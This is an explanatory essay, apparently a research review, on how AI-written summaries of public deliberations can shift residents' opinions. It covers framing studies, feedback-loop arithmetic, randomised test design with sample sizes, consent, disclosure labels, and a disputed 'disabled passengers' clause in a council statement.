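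People conform to reported levels of public support, even false ones. *Polarizing Political Polls* (2023) tested charts of public support for five policies. Two of the policies were popular with both parties, but the charts made them look much less popular than they were. Participants' attitudes moved towards the levels of support shown in the charts, which contained no arguments.

*Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to summarising a discussion, in which 144 people read simulated online threads. Readers conformed more to the majority when they saw the percentage of commenters who agreed than when they read the comments alone. Written summaries made polarised threads look balanced, and readers changed their opinions less.

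A summary can also influence people by keeping their views from changing. Organisers would notice this only by comparing them with people who saw no summary. The participants had taken no part in the thread they read. A resident would probably notice if the summary described a lopsided argument at her own table as balanced, but she couldn't tell whether it had done the same for the other four tables.

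### Framing with accurate facts

A summary can frame a discussion without containing anything false. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* examined 159 neutral news articles whose three AI summaries were all more negative than the original, and 70 articles expressing no fear whose three summaries were all more fearful. The summaries had mostly condensed claims and weakened the hedging, without inventing anything. A facilitator who followed the source links in such a summary might find support for every phrase.

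Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this kind of framing in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had 1,912 Americans read about two historical events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read accurate summaries that GPT-4o wrote without being told to take sides. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

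The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o. Dividing this difference by the typical spread of answers gives an effect size (d) of 0.14, which is small. When the researchers had GPT-4o write from a liberal viewpoint, the average rose to 3.67, so the model's default slant had about half the effect of a deliberate one. These figures come from one older model and two events, and another model could lean more, less or the other way.

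Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested deliberately one-sided summaries in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 American adults a page of mock search results about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of the twelve results on each page, four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, which GPT-4o had written from the same results with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

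People who read a summary of benefits rated the subject 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who read a summary of harms rated it 0.40 points lower (d was about 0.25 and 0.27). A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes more than one in the middle. Summaries of benefits had the most effect on people who knew little about the issue. The summaries contained only information already in the results, so framing is the most natural explanation, although some people may have read only the summary carefully.

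This is good evidence that framing can change people's views, but we can't infer much from it about how far an ordinary deliberation summary would. A sensible council wouldn't tell its model to report only one side. Residents also know their own town and have just heard the arguments, so they should be harder to sway than someone reading about raw milk for the first time. But they may treat the council's summary as the view of the whole room, which could give it more authority than a search summary of a few websites.

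### Whether people see the summary first

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *First Impressions* that a summary's influence depends heavily on when people see it. They asked 278 people to judge four Amazon products as if buying for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and once more after seeing the other. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgements.

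The summary moved people's attitudes in its own direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and people sided with the reviews when the two conflicted.

People were poor judges of this influence. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6 per cent of cases, but it influenced them more than the reviews did in 27 to 28 per cent. Wang and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and someone can reasonably find the reviews more helpful even if the summary changed their views more. Still, asking residents "Did the summary change your mind?" would be an unreliable way to measure its influence.

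The council's residents hear one another before they read a summary, which is similar to the order in which the summary had less influence. They also have more at stake than a shopper reading strangers' reviews, because some of the remarks are their own. But residents lose the protection of this order if the facilitator opens the next round by reading out the summary, and anyone who arrives late or joins online may see the summary first.

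### How a slanted summary can reinforce itself

Opening a discussion with the last summary also creates a feedback loop. Residents repeat its points and phrases, the software transcribes them, and the model treats them as new evidence of what residents think. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media that support the first step. AI summaries made people's comments more similar in meaning to the summaries. The comments also improved in quality, and some of the similarity may have come from people keeping to the subject.

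The next step requires a model that shifts opinions when it restates them. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. They scored how strongly each text supported or opposed its topic before and after. The models introduced consistent slants; for example, one of Google's Gemma models made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism.

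Tsirtsis and colleagues then worked out what happens when people keep reacting to one another's edited opinions. At each step, a person's new opinion is a mixture:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × other people's opinions as the AI presents them

Here λ is the person's stubbornness, the weight they put on what they thought at the start. In the simplest version, the AI pulls every opinion part of the way towards a point that it treats as neutral:

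presented opinion = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × neutral point

Their model describes posts on a social network, but the same arithmetic can illustrate a series of summaries. Suppose the residents' support for exemptions averages 50 out of 100, the AI's neutral point is 70, and m is 0.9, so each summary reports the average as a tenth of the way closer to 70 than it is. The first summary reports 52. If λ is 0.3, the residents' real average rises to 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 52, or 51.4. The next summary reports this as 53.3, which raises the real average to 52.3. After many rounds the real average settles at 53.8, nearly 4 points above where it started, although the first summary overstated it by only 2.

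If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift is the original slant multiplied by:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With the same slant of 2 points, the result depends on how stubborn people are:

| Weight on original opinion (λ) | Multiplier | Final shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 9.5 |

The loop amplifies the slant only if people are fairly open to influence. In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with 60 per cent of them using AI to edit their posts, the shift was up to 8.9 times the original slant.

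The loop has little time to shift people's views in an evening with only two rounds. In the example, the average has moved by 2.3 points after two rounds, barely more than the slant in the first summary. Residents also hear each other directly, which should weaken the effect. The risk is greater in a month-long online consultation, because newcomers may know the earlier discussion only through its summaries.

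A summary's slant may come from a single line in the model's instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues copied the published instructions for X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to a post, and ran them on 78 posts about abortion. Grok supported the position of posts opposing abortion more often than that of posts defending abortion rights. One instruction was to challenge mainstream narratives, and without it neither measure of bias was statistically significant. Organisers can check their own instructions by summarising a practice transcript several times, leaving out a different instruction each time.

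To check whether the model's summary is shaping the discussion it will summarise next, the organisers could open the second round with the summary at some tables and with the full list of claims at others. If the transcripts from the tables given the summary are much closer to it than those from the other tables, participants are probably repeating what the model wrote.

### Comparing the influence of AI with Deliberative Polls

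An organiser might accept AI changing people's views if it changes them in the way a good discussion would have. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) applies this standard to chatbots. It uses 65 policy proposals from four American Deliberative Polls, which had recorded how opinion changed after balanced briefings, small-group discussion and questions to experts. The proposals covered voting reform, energy, taxes and benefits, and rules for AI chatbots.

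They then recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated a set of proposals from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models, and rated the proposals again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average. A quarter of the participants, the control group, talked to the chatbot about travel instead.

Average opinion after the chats tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. The control group showed no such relationship, so using a chatbot doesn't by itself explain the result. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

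The spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation of answers, fell by 0.13 points in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the chats. That rise was not clearly different from the control group's (p = 0.07), so we can't conclude that the chatbots drove people apart, but they didn't bring them together. The gap between Democrats and Republicans also narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and showed no significant change after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than a political opponent would, though they didn't test this.

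The chatbot results apply only loosely to summaries. A chatbot can draw on everything it has learned and answer one person's questions in private, while the council's model condenses what forty people said into a text that everybody reads. Opinions did converge in the Habermas Machine experiments, where people read a statement about their own group, so the lack of convergence after private chats may not apply to summaries.

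The council can't use the benchmark directly either, since nobody has held a Deliberative Poll on its city centre, but it can borrow the method. If people at some tables talk without a summary, their opinions show the effect of discussion alone. The organisers can then check whether opinions at the other tables move in the same direction and whether they draw closer together. A match would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a model can shift people's opinions in a good direction for bad reasons.

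### Measuring opinion at three points

One experiment shows how to separate the AI's effect from that of the discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed a policy by text chat in groups of three. The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, and letting police use live facial recognition in public.

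Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they thought, what they actually knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone gave their opinion on a seven-point scale at the start, after this exercise and after the discussion. The average changes, regardless of direction, were as follows:

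| Stage | Chatbot | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|
| During the exercise | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| During the discussion | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| From start to finish | 0.73 | 0.79 |

People who used the chatbot changed their minds earlier, while the others caught up during the discussion. Li and colleagues could see this because they also surveyed participants partway through. If they had done so only at the start and the finish, the chatbot would have seemed to make no difference. Those who watched the video changed their answers by 0.24 points, so the chatbot added only about 0.18. The changes at each stage add up to more than the total change because some people moved one way and then back.

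Opinion moved in the same direction in all conditions, which suggests that the chatbot did not push people towards one side. That finding doesn't carry over to summaries, because Li and colleagues had told the chatbot to stay neutral and, with no group discussion to report, it had little opportunity to frame one or suggest a consensus.

The study's main result was that groups argued better after using the chatbot than after the video (d = 0.31). The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. The same Gemma model ran the chatbot and scored the quality of the discussions, which is a mild concern, although checks against another model and human raters supported its scores.

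For an update round, the three measurements should come before the discussion, after the discussion but before anyone sees a summary, and after people have read it. Here are some invented averages for the council's question about cars:

| | Before the discussion | After the discussion | After the summary or a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables with a summary | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Tables without one | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

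At the tables with a summary, the average fell by 0.6 points in the last stage. It also fell by 0.2 at the tables that only had a break, perhaps because people kept thinking. The estimated effect of the summary is the difference:

(4.6 − 5.2) − (5.1 − 5.3) = −0.4

With only the first and last measurements, an organiser might have credited the summary with the whole fall of 1.4 points.

Asking questions can make people think, so Li and colleagues asked only for people's stance at the start and left their other questions until later. The council could do the same, saving the factual questions and the estimate of the room's opinion for the end. If it randomly chooses which tables get a summary, it only needs to compare the final answers of tables that got one with those of tables that didn't.

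### Why a human summary is the fair comparison

Comparing an AI summary with no summary tests whether the summary influences people, but not whether AI is the reason, because a person summarizing a discussion also has to choose what to include and how to word it. Shu and colleagues could identify GPT-4o's slant only by comparing its output with human-written text, which has its own slant.

Human facilitators can have a large influence on what a group decides. When São Tomé and Príncipe held a national forum on its economic priorities in 2004, the organisers randomly assigned discussion leaders to local meetings. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) found in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* that the priorities a meeting chose depended substantially on who led it.

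Other evidence is less dramatic. In the 2024 Habermas Machine experiments, opinions converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement won as when the AI's did. In the experiment with three fictional cities, untrained human facilitators made no clear difference to which city groups chose. But even in Deliberative Polling, where moderators avoid rephrasing, experts have to decide what goes into the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can make that choice from a neutral position.

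Suppose an AI summary moves people's views by 0.4 points. Using it instead of a human summary increases the influence on participants if the human summary moves them by only 0.1 points, but not if it moves them by 0.5. The council would also want to know the direction of each shift, because two summaries can move people equally far in opposite directions.

### Designing the test

A fuller test would give tables one of four things after they have talked:

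| What the table receives | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| A break of the same length | – | The baseline |
| Selected quotations | The break | Seeing some of the remarks again |
| A human summary | The quotations | Condensing and rewording the discussion |
| An AI summary | The human summary | Having a model write it |

The test could run like this:

1. The organisers publish their main question and how they will analyse it. The comparison between the AI summary and the human one should come first, since anyone who tries all six possible comparisons has a good chance of finding something by luck.

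2. Residents state their opinion, talk for 20 minutes and state it again.

3. Only then does software assign each table at random to one of the four conditions. The facilitators can't run the discussion differently in anticipation, because they don't yet know what their table will get.

4. The human writers and the model work from the same transcript, with the same instructions and length limit. Several people should write summaries, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually good or opinionated writer. All the tables wait equally long, even though the model finishes sooner.

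5. Software picks the quotations by a fixed rule, such as one remark from each speaker at random. A person or model who chose them could steer the table without writing a word.

6. Residents read what their table received and state their opinion a third time. They then answer the factual questions and estimate how many people in the room support a ban.

Both kinds of summary should carry the same heading, so that residents react to the text and not to its author. The heading may matter less than expected, however. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages moved readers by almost 10 points out of 100, with no significant difference between messages labeled as written by an AI and those labeled as written by a human. People may care more about who wrote a summary of their own words, so a larger trial could vary the heading separately.

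To measure framing, the organisers could ask people who don't know who wrote each summary to compare it with the transcript and rate which way it leans. If tables consistently move the way their summary leans, framing is probably influencing them. To measure conformity, the organisers could add the number of supporters to a random half of the summaries and see whether the tables that receive those summaries move further towards the majority than the others.

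### How many people the test needs

The test has to assign whole tables, because residents at the same table talk to each other. If half of a table read the summary, they would soon tell the other half about it. But people at one table also influence one another's answers, so eight residents at a table provide less information than eight who have never met. The design effect measures how much less:

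design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of people at a table and ρ is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between tables rather than within them. With tables of eight and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.1, or 1.7. So 800 residents at 100 tables give about as much information as 470 people who answer independently (800 / 1.7).

The ρ of 0.1 is an assumption, and a long discussion that brings the views at each table closer together could easily raise it. The 800 people would count as about 590 independent participants with a ρ of 0.05, and about 330 with a ρ of 0.2. Organisers can estimate ρ from a pilot. Smaller tables help, since 800 people in groups of four would count as about 615 at a ρ of 0.1.

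The number of people also depends on the size of the effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d between two conditions, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each condition needs roughly:

people = 15.7 / d² × design effect

With tables of eight and a ρ of 0.1, this gives:

| Effect to detect (d) | People in each condition | People in all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 200 | 800 |
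| 0.25, similar to the one-sided search summaries | 430 | 1,700 |
| 0.14, similar to GPT-4o's default slant | 1,360 | 5,400 |

A trial with 800 people would therefore probably miss an effect as large as the one in either study. Finding no significant difference between AI and human summaries would be weak evidence that they have the same influence. If the organisers dropped the quotations and the break, they could put all 800 people into the main comparison, which could then detect a d of about 0.26. Analysing how each person's answer changed, instead of only the final answer, would also help, because much of the variation comes from opinions people already held.

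No single council could run the full test, because its forty residents at five tables provide about as much statistical information as 24 independent people, and one persuasive speaker could account for the whole difference between tables. A large online event could run it. The 2022 deliberation on bullying in virtual worlds, for example, brought together more than 6,000 people on the Stanford platform. Councils could also run the same protocol and pool the results from their tables.

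A council on its own can still ask its question three times, before the discussion, after it, and after the summary, to see when people changed their views. If opinion hardly changes during the discussion and then shifts sharply when the summary appears, the facilitator should check the summary against the transcript before anyone votes.

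## Disclosure, consent and control over the wording

Before the session, the council must give the facilitator the authority to hold back the vote if they find that a summary has swayed the room, so that nobody has to argue about who has that authority while forty people wait. The council must also decide beforehand what residents agree to when software records them, who chooses the model and its instructions, who may reject a draft, what the council keeps and publishes, how someone gets a sentence corrected, and when voters learn that a model wrote a statement.

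### Consent and records

A single tick-box for "I agree to be recorded" doesn't establish which uses of the recording a resident accepts. She may be happy for software to transcribe her, but not for her neighbours to replay her voice or for the city to print her words. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, a detailed but untested design by Wajdi Zaghouani, recommends tiered consent, which specifies who can see the links between the wording and people's contributions. The council could ask for separate consent to transcribe the recording, let other residents follow source links to it, publish quotations, and keep the transcript for research.

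Source links let people check a statement, but they also reveal who made the original remark. Zaghouani warns that detailed attribution may discourage people from speaking candidly about sensitive matters. Deleting names does little to protect people in a meeting of forty, where everyone can identify the nurse who finishes after the last bus. Zaghouani also suggests differential privacy, which adds small random amounts to published totals so that nobody can work out one person's answer. This works much better in a consultation of 5,000 people than in a meeting of forty, where the random amounts could be as large as the differences the council cares about.

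Some residents will refuse to be recorded, and a microphone in the middle of the table would pick them up anyway. The council could seat them at a table with no recorder, where a human note-taker types their points into the list of claims. The council should also tell each resident that if she withdraws later, it can delete her recording and source links but can't remove her influence from a statement that thirty-nine others have already discussed and voted on.

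The council needs to keep the audio long enough to settle complaints about the wording, but has little reason to keep it after that. If a company supplies the model, the contract should specify whether the company may store the transcripts or train on them. Zaghouani also wants binding terms on how an institution may use the results, partly because software that sorts people by opinion could be used for surveillance. Recording and data-protection laws differ between countries, so a council needs legal advice as well as a consent form.

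A useful log would include the model's name and version, its exact instructions, every draft, every human edit with the reason for it, and every complaint with its outcome. The council can publish nearly all of this without names. Zaghouani's list also includes tags for the emotion in each contribution, but the council would do better to leave those out because software easily mistakes a less fluent speaker for a hesitant one.

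### Who controls the model and the drafts

If the city's transport department already wants a ban, it shouldn't be the only body writing the model's instructions. Zaghouani shows how much those settings can matter. His design scores each draft on four quantities:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Endorsement is the predicted support. Coverage measures how closely the draft matches each cluster of contributions, and diversity measures this for minority clusters only. Erasure rises when the draft leaves out objections that people flagged as important. The four weights add up to 1.

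Suppose the model writes two drafts for the council. Draft A says that the city should balance the needs of everyone who uses the centre. Draft B is the ban with exemptions. The scores are invented:

| | Endorsement | Coverage | Diversity | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Draft B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A wins by 0.64 to 0.60 when endorsement has a weight of 0.7 and each of the others has 0.1, but B wins by 0.50 to 0.38 when endorsement has 0.4 and each of the others has 0.2. Whoever sets the weights before the deliberation therefore decides whether the platitude (A) or the policy (B) wins.

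Zaghouani proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives agree in advance on a permitted range for each weight and sign the agreement as a "deliberation constitution". A council that uses plain written instructions instead of weights can do much the same. Two or three residents could read the instructions beforehand, and the organisers could then keep the instructions and the model version fixed until the last vote.

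His design lets a facilitator veto any output, with a written reason. Participants can force a reconsideration if enough of them object, for example 20 per cent, which would be eight people at the council. If one resident at each of the five tables depends on the late bus, those five can't reach the threshold, even if they all object to the same sentence. The threshold works for general discontent with a draft, but a single confirmed misreport should be enough to reject a draft.

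### Getting a sentence corrected

In Zaghouani's procedure, a participant flags the clause that misrepresents them, attaches what they originally said and explains the problem in up to 100 words. The model then offers two or three other phrasings. If the dispute continues, a human facilitator takes over. The target for reviewing a challenge is four hours, which could work in a month-long online consultation, but an evening meeting needs someone at each table who can deal with a complaint in minutes.

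Each person gets about three challenges per round, to stop anyone from flooding the system, and people from underrepresented clusters get more. Zaghouani's example formula is 3 + 2 × (1 − p), where p is the cluster's share of representation. Someone from a cluster with a 6 per cent share would get 4.9 challenges, compared with 3.8 for someone from a cluster with 60 per cent. The difference is about one challenge, which won't do much for a person who has never filed a complaint. Having a facilitator ask the quieter residents whether the draft states their views correctly would probably help more.

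*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets out what any right to contest an AI-supported decision needs in practice. People must know they can object, and objecting must be easy. They need short, published deadlines, an impartial second look and reasons in language they recognise. If an institution misses its deadline, it shouldn't treat its silence as a refusal. The paper also calls for a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rules that changed as a result. For the council, the register could be a single page listing each disputed phrase, who ruled on it and why.

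A complaints form can do harm if nobody has a duty to reply. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that when an institution turns people's testimony into logged data and gives no substantive response, it damages their sense of themselves as political agents. Even if the theory is not wholly right, a resident who explains that the model misrepresented her and gets only a reference number in reply has good reason not to take part again.

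### Telling voters that a model wrote a statement

Small and colleagues would rather not show voters which statements a model wrote, since that could change the votes. But hiding the model's role entirely would mislead people, and the terms of service for GPT and Claude required disclosure in 2023. The researchers therefore suggest two compromises, which the table compares with a plain label.

| When voters find out | What they know as they vote | Main weakness |
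|---|---|---|
| A general notice during the conversation, with the AI-written statements identified at the end | Some statements come from a model | People who leave early never learn which |
| Right after voting on each statement | Nothing about this statement, but something about earlier ones | Each disclosure can affect later votes |
| A label from the start | A model wrote this statement | Votes may reflect opinions of AI |

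The general notice leaves individual statements unlabelled, but it may make people suspicious of all of them. A resident who writes unusually tidy prose could lose votes because others think the model wrote her statements. Telling people after each vote is more open, and it reaches those who leave halfway. After three or four disclosures, though, voters may start to recognise the model's style, and their later votes would no longer be blind. Small and colleagues tested neither option.

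Labelling a proposal as written by AI could move votes in either direction. People who distrust AI may vote against a proposal they would otherwise support. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* summarises a letter about the Habermas Machine in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may trust an AI mediator because they think it is objective. They add that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the model. If participants do trust AI for this reason, the label would make them more likely to support the proposal.

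Even a small penalty matters if it falls mostly on one opinion group. In the council's second vote, 19 of the 24 people in the larger group and 10 of the 16 in the smaller one backed the car ban with exemptions, which gives a group-informed consensus of 20/26 × 11/18, or 0.47. If a label put off three supporters in the smaller group, the score would fall to 0.34, a drop of more than a quarter caused by the label rather than by views on cars.

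Disclosing the use of AI may often have only a modest effect. Labels made no significant difference to how much AI-written policy messages persuaded readers. The bot that Vuk and colleagues built widened online discussions even though participants knew it was a bot. It took its arguments from a list that the researchers had compiled with the help of 66 experts from politics, academia and civil society, and an organiser could disclose that kind of information too. The German science news service idw reports on a study in which participants learned that a machine had generated the debate answers they had been reading. Most did not change their views on regulating AI, but over 85 per cent wanted the use of such technology disclosed. None of these studies measured how people vote on a statement about their own town.

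An online consultation could use the second compromise and let people change their vote once they know who wrote the statement. If 290 people agree at first and 265 still agree after the disclosure, the council can estimate roughly how much the authorship matters. To do so, it must also offer a second vote on human-written statements, because some people will change their answer whenever they are asked twice. The second vote should count as the result, because voters are entitled to the information. The council should announce that rule beforehand, or it will be tempted to pick whichever total it prefers.

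There is little reason to hide the model's role from the residents in the room, who already know that it drafts the statements. By the time they vote, a facilitator has struck out the invented hours and two speakers have confirmed the exemptions, so "AI-written" would describe the text poorly. A short note such as "A language model drafted this from remarks at table 2, and the facilitator removed one phrase" would be more informative.

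### Whether people will come at all

Disclosure starts with the invitation, where it may affect who turns up. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 survey of 1,850 people chosen to match the adult population of Germany. Each person read descriptions of about six of twelve tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Three of the tasks, chosen at random, were described as done by AI tools and the other three as done by humans. After each description, people said how interested they would be in taking part and answered five questions about the quality they expected, including whether they trusted the process and whether people like them would be heard.

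| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected good quality | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Both figures count answers above the midpoint of the scale. The average gap in willingness was 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, so most people were not strongly put off. But even a small gap could matter, because organisers of public meetings already struggle to fill seats.

The penalty was especially clear for summarising, structuring arguments and aggregating opinions, which are the tasks an update round would give to a model. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch were surprised that people rated AI about as highly as humans for checking facts, which they considered the harder job for it. Of the 761 people who had rejected an AI-run format at least once, 45 per cent mentioned distrust or fear of AI and 13 per cent said they preferred dealing with humans. (A language model sorted these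 answers.)

The penalty varied with people's attitude to AI but not with their general attitude to technology. It was small or absent among those who saw large benefits in AI or thought it could develop a personality or morals, and bigger among those who saw large risks. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide" because it doesn't follow the familiar lines of education and income. For the council, this means the residents most likely to catch a bad draft may stay away.

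People who have taken part give quite different ratings. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators, and more than nine in ten in Jigsaw's national conversation felt that the summary represented them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 181 people in which those who used an AI-supported tool rated decisions as more legitimate, even though they did not welcome them. Another trial, on the participation platform adhocracy+, tested software that recommends comments to users. According to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, the software increased participation and improved people's view of the discussion without reducing their sense of autonomy.

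These results don't contradict the German survey, because the two kinds of study had different participants. Most research on AI mediation required or paid people to take part, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out, and satisfaction ratings leave out anyone who declined. Using a system may also improve people's opinion of it. The survey measured first reactions to one sentence about AI, and none of its respondents used a system.

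Each person in the survey read about both AI and human facilitators, which may have sharpened the contrast. No description combined the two, so the survey can't show how people would react to a model that drafts under a human facilitator's supervision. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also want evidence from other countries, and attitudes may have shifted since early 2025. A council could run its own small test by including the same sentence about AI in every invitation, adding a description of the human checks to half of them, and comparing who accepts. A council that left the AI out of its invitations would fill more seats at first, but it would lose those extra participants when they arrived and found the recorders on the tables.

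### A disputed clause

Whether a model should draft such statements at all is a separate dispute, which one phrase in the council's statement illustrates. The statement exempts "deliveries and disabled passengers". At the first table, a man had talked about driving his father, and a woman with a bad hip had said that she can't walk far either. The model chose the word "disabled", which neither of them had used. The man approved the draft because his father has a disabled parking badge, but the woman doesn't have one. After 29 of the 40 residents had voted for the statement, a city official read the exemption as covering only badge holders, and the woman objected.

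Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would see this as a warning. They accept that good summaries could help democracy by letting governments take in far more of what the public says, but they worry about people on the losing side. One purpose of a democratic procedure is to give losers a clear reason to accept defeat. Everyone understands a majority vote, but if the wording came from a model that can subtly change what people meant, the woman has a ready-made reason to reject the result. Lazar and Manuali cite an attempt to summarise public comments for an American government agency in which language models often made such changes.

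Anyone can rerun an ordinary voting rule, such as the Schulze method, on the same ballots and get the same winner. A language model might summarise the same transcript as "disabled passengers" today and "people who cannot walk far" tomorrow, and nobody can inspect the step that made the difference. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) raises a similar concern and suggests that when the stakes are high, organisers should perhaps prefer simpler algorithms for the core functions, even if a language model would do the job better.

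One fair objection is that a tired council clerk could have written "disabled passengers" too. Lazar and Manuali answer that a clerk can be held to account, that the biases of many clerks tend to cancel out, and that one model's bias can spread across every consultation that uses it. I think the objection still partly holds here, because the council's facilitator can be held to account for the wording in the clerk's place.

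The residents' vote removes part of the problem, because people, not the model, decided. But the woman could vote for a ban with that exemption or a ban with none, and she never saw the version she wanted. The total of 29 may also hide a disagreement, if some voters were thinking of badges and others of her. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) makes this objection to the Habermas Machine, because high ratings can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the model found a phrase that everyone could accept.

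Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should stay out of formal decisions and instead help with informal public debate, where people look for information and form their views. They would welcome forums such as Recursive Public as long as nobody uses them to settle disputes. By that standard, the council may draft statements this way if the vote only advises councillors, but people should write the ballot if the vote is binding. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that AI facilitation solves the right problem, because deliberation lacks willing citizens more than it lacks facilitators. The German survey gives some support to that point.

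Enríquez and colleagues are more hopeful, though they too want models kept away from formal decisions. Two of them helped to develop Deliberation.io, which gives those two a stake in the answer. The group argues that AI can translate, summarise and moderate at a scale no team of facilitators could manage, while people do the reasoning and reach the conclusions. They distinguish software that finds agreement among positions people have written from software that generates a consensus statement, which risks replacing the discussion it is meant to help.

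On a strict reading, the council's draft falls on the wrong side of that line. A model that only discovered agreement would have put forward the woman's own words, "I can't walk far", and shown how many others had said something similar. Their safeguards allow a looser reading. People should be asked to approve the model's wording and should see several options, because a single recommendation tends to anchor them. The residents would then have chosen between "disabled passengers", "people with a disabled parking badge" and "anyone who cannot walk far", and the ambiguity would have become clear before the vote.

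Somebody still decides which three options appear on the ballot. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) separates that decision from help with wording. A model may help people say what they mean if they can see and contest the text before anyone else reads it. But the model must not use a process nobody can check to choose which of those statements other people see. For the council, the woman would approve her own wording, and a published rule would determine which options go on the ballot.

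Zaghouani assumes that some wording will be wrong and gives people a way to contest it. In his worked example, which closely resembles this case, 12 of the 200 participants in an imagined deliberation on urban transport argue for disability access. The draft mentions "inclusive design", but the software scores its match with what the 12 said at 0.52, and anything under 0.7 counts as underrepresented. One of the 12 objects that the clause omits wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which was their main point. The model generates three alternatives, she picks one, and the software rescores the statement and logs the change.

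The design also tests whether a contribution influenced a clause by deleting the contribution and having the model rewrite the clause. If the model still writes "disabled passengers" without the woman's remark, the phrase probably came from the man's. This test gives better evidence than a similarity score, but it is slow. Zaghouani estimates roughly an hour of processing and review for 500 participants, including 15 minutes for these tests and 30 for the facilitator.

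His example lets one participant pick the new phrase without giving the other 199 a say before it enters the statement. That omission matters once people vote, although a later vote would let them reject the whole text. The woman is entitled to a summary that reports what she said, and she shouldn't need anyone else's approval for that, but she isn't entitled to have her exemption in the residents' statement. Exempting "anyone who cannot walk far" would let in many more cars than exempting "people with a disabled parking badge", and some of the 29 might oppose it.

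The facilitator should correct the summary at once and put both readings of the clause to a vote as new statements. If the residents have already gone home, the council can send both versions to all forty. Until they answer, the council should publish the woman's objection beside the statement and tell the official that the residents have not yet decided who counts as disabled.
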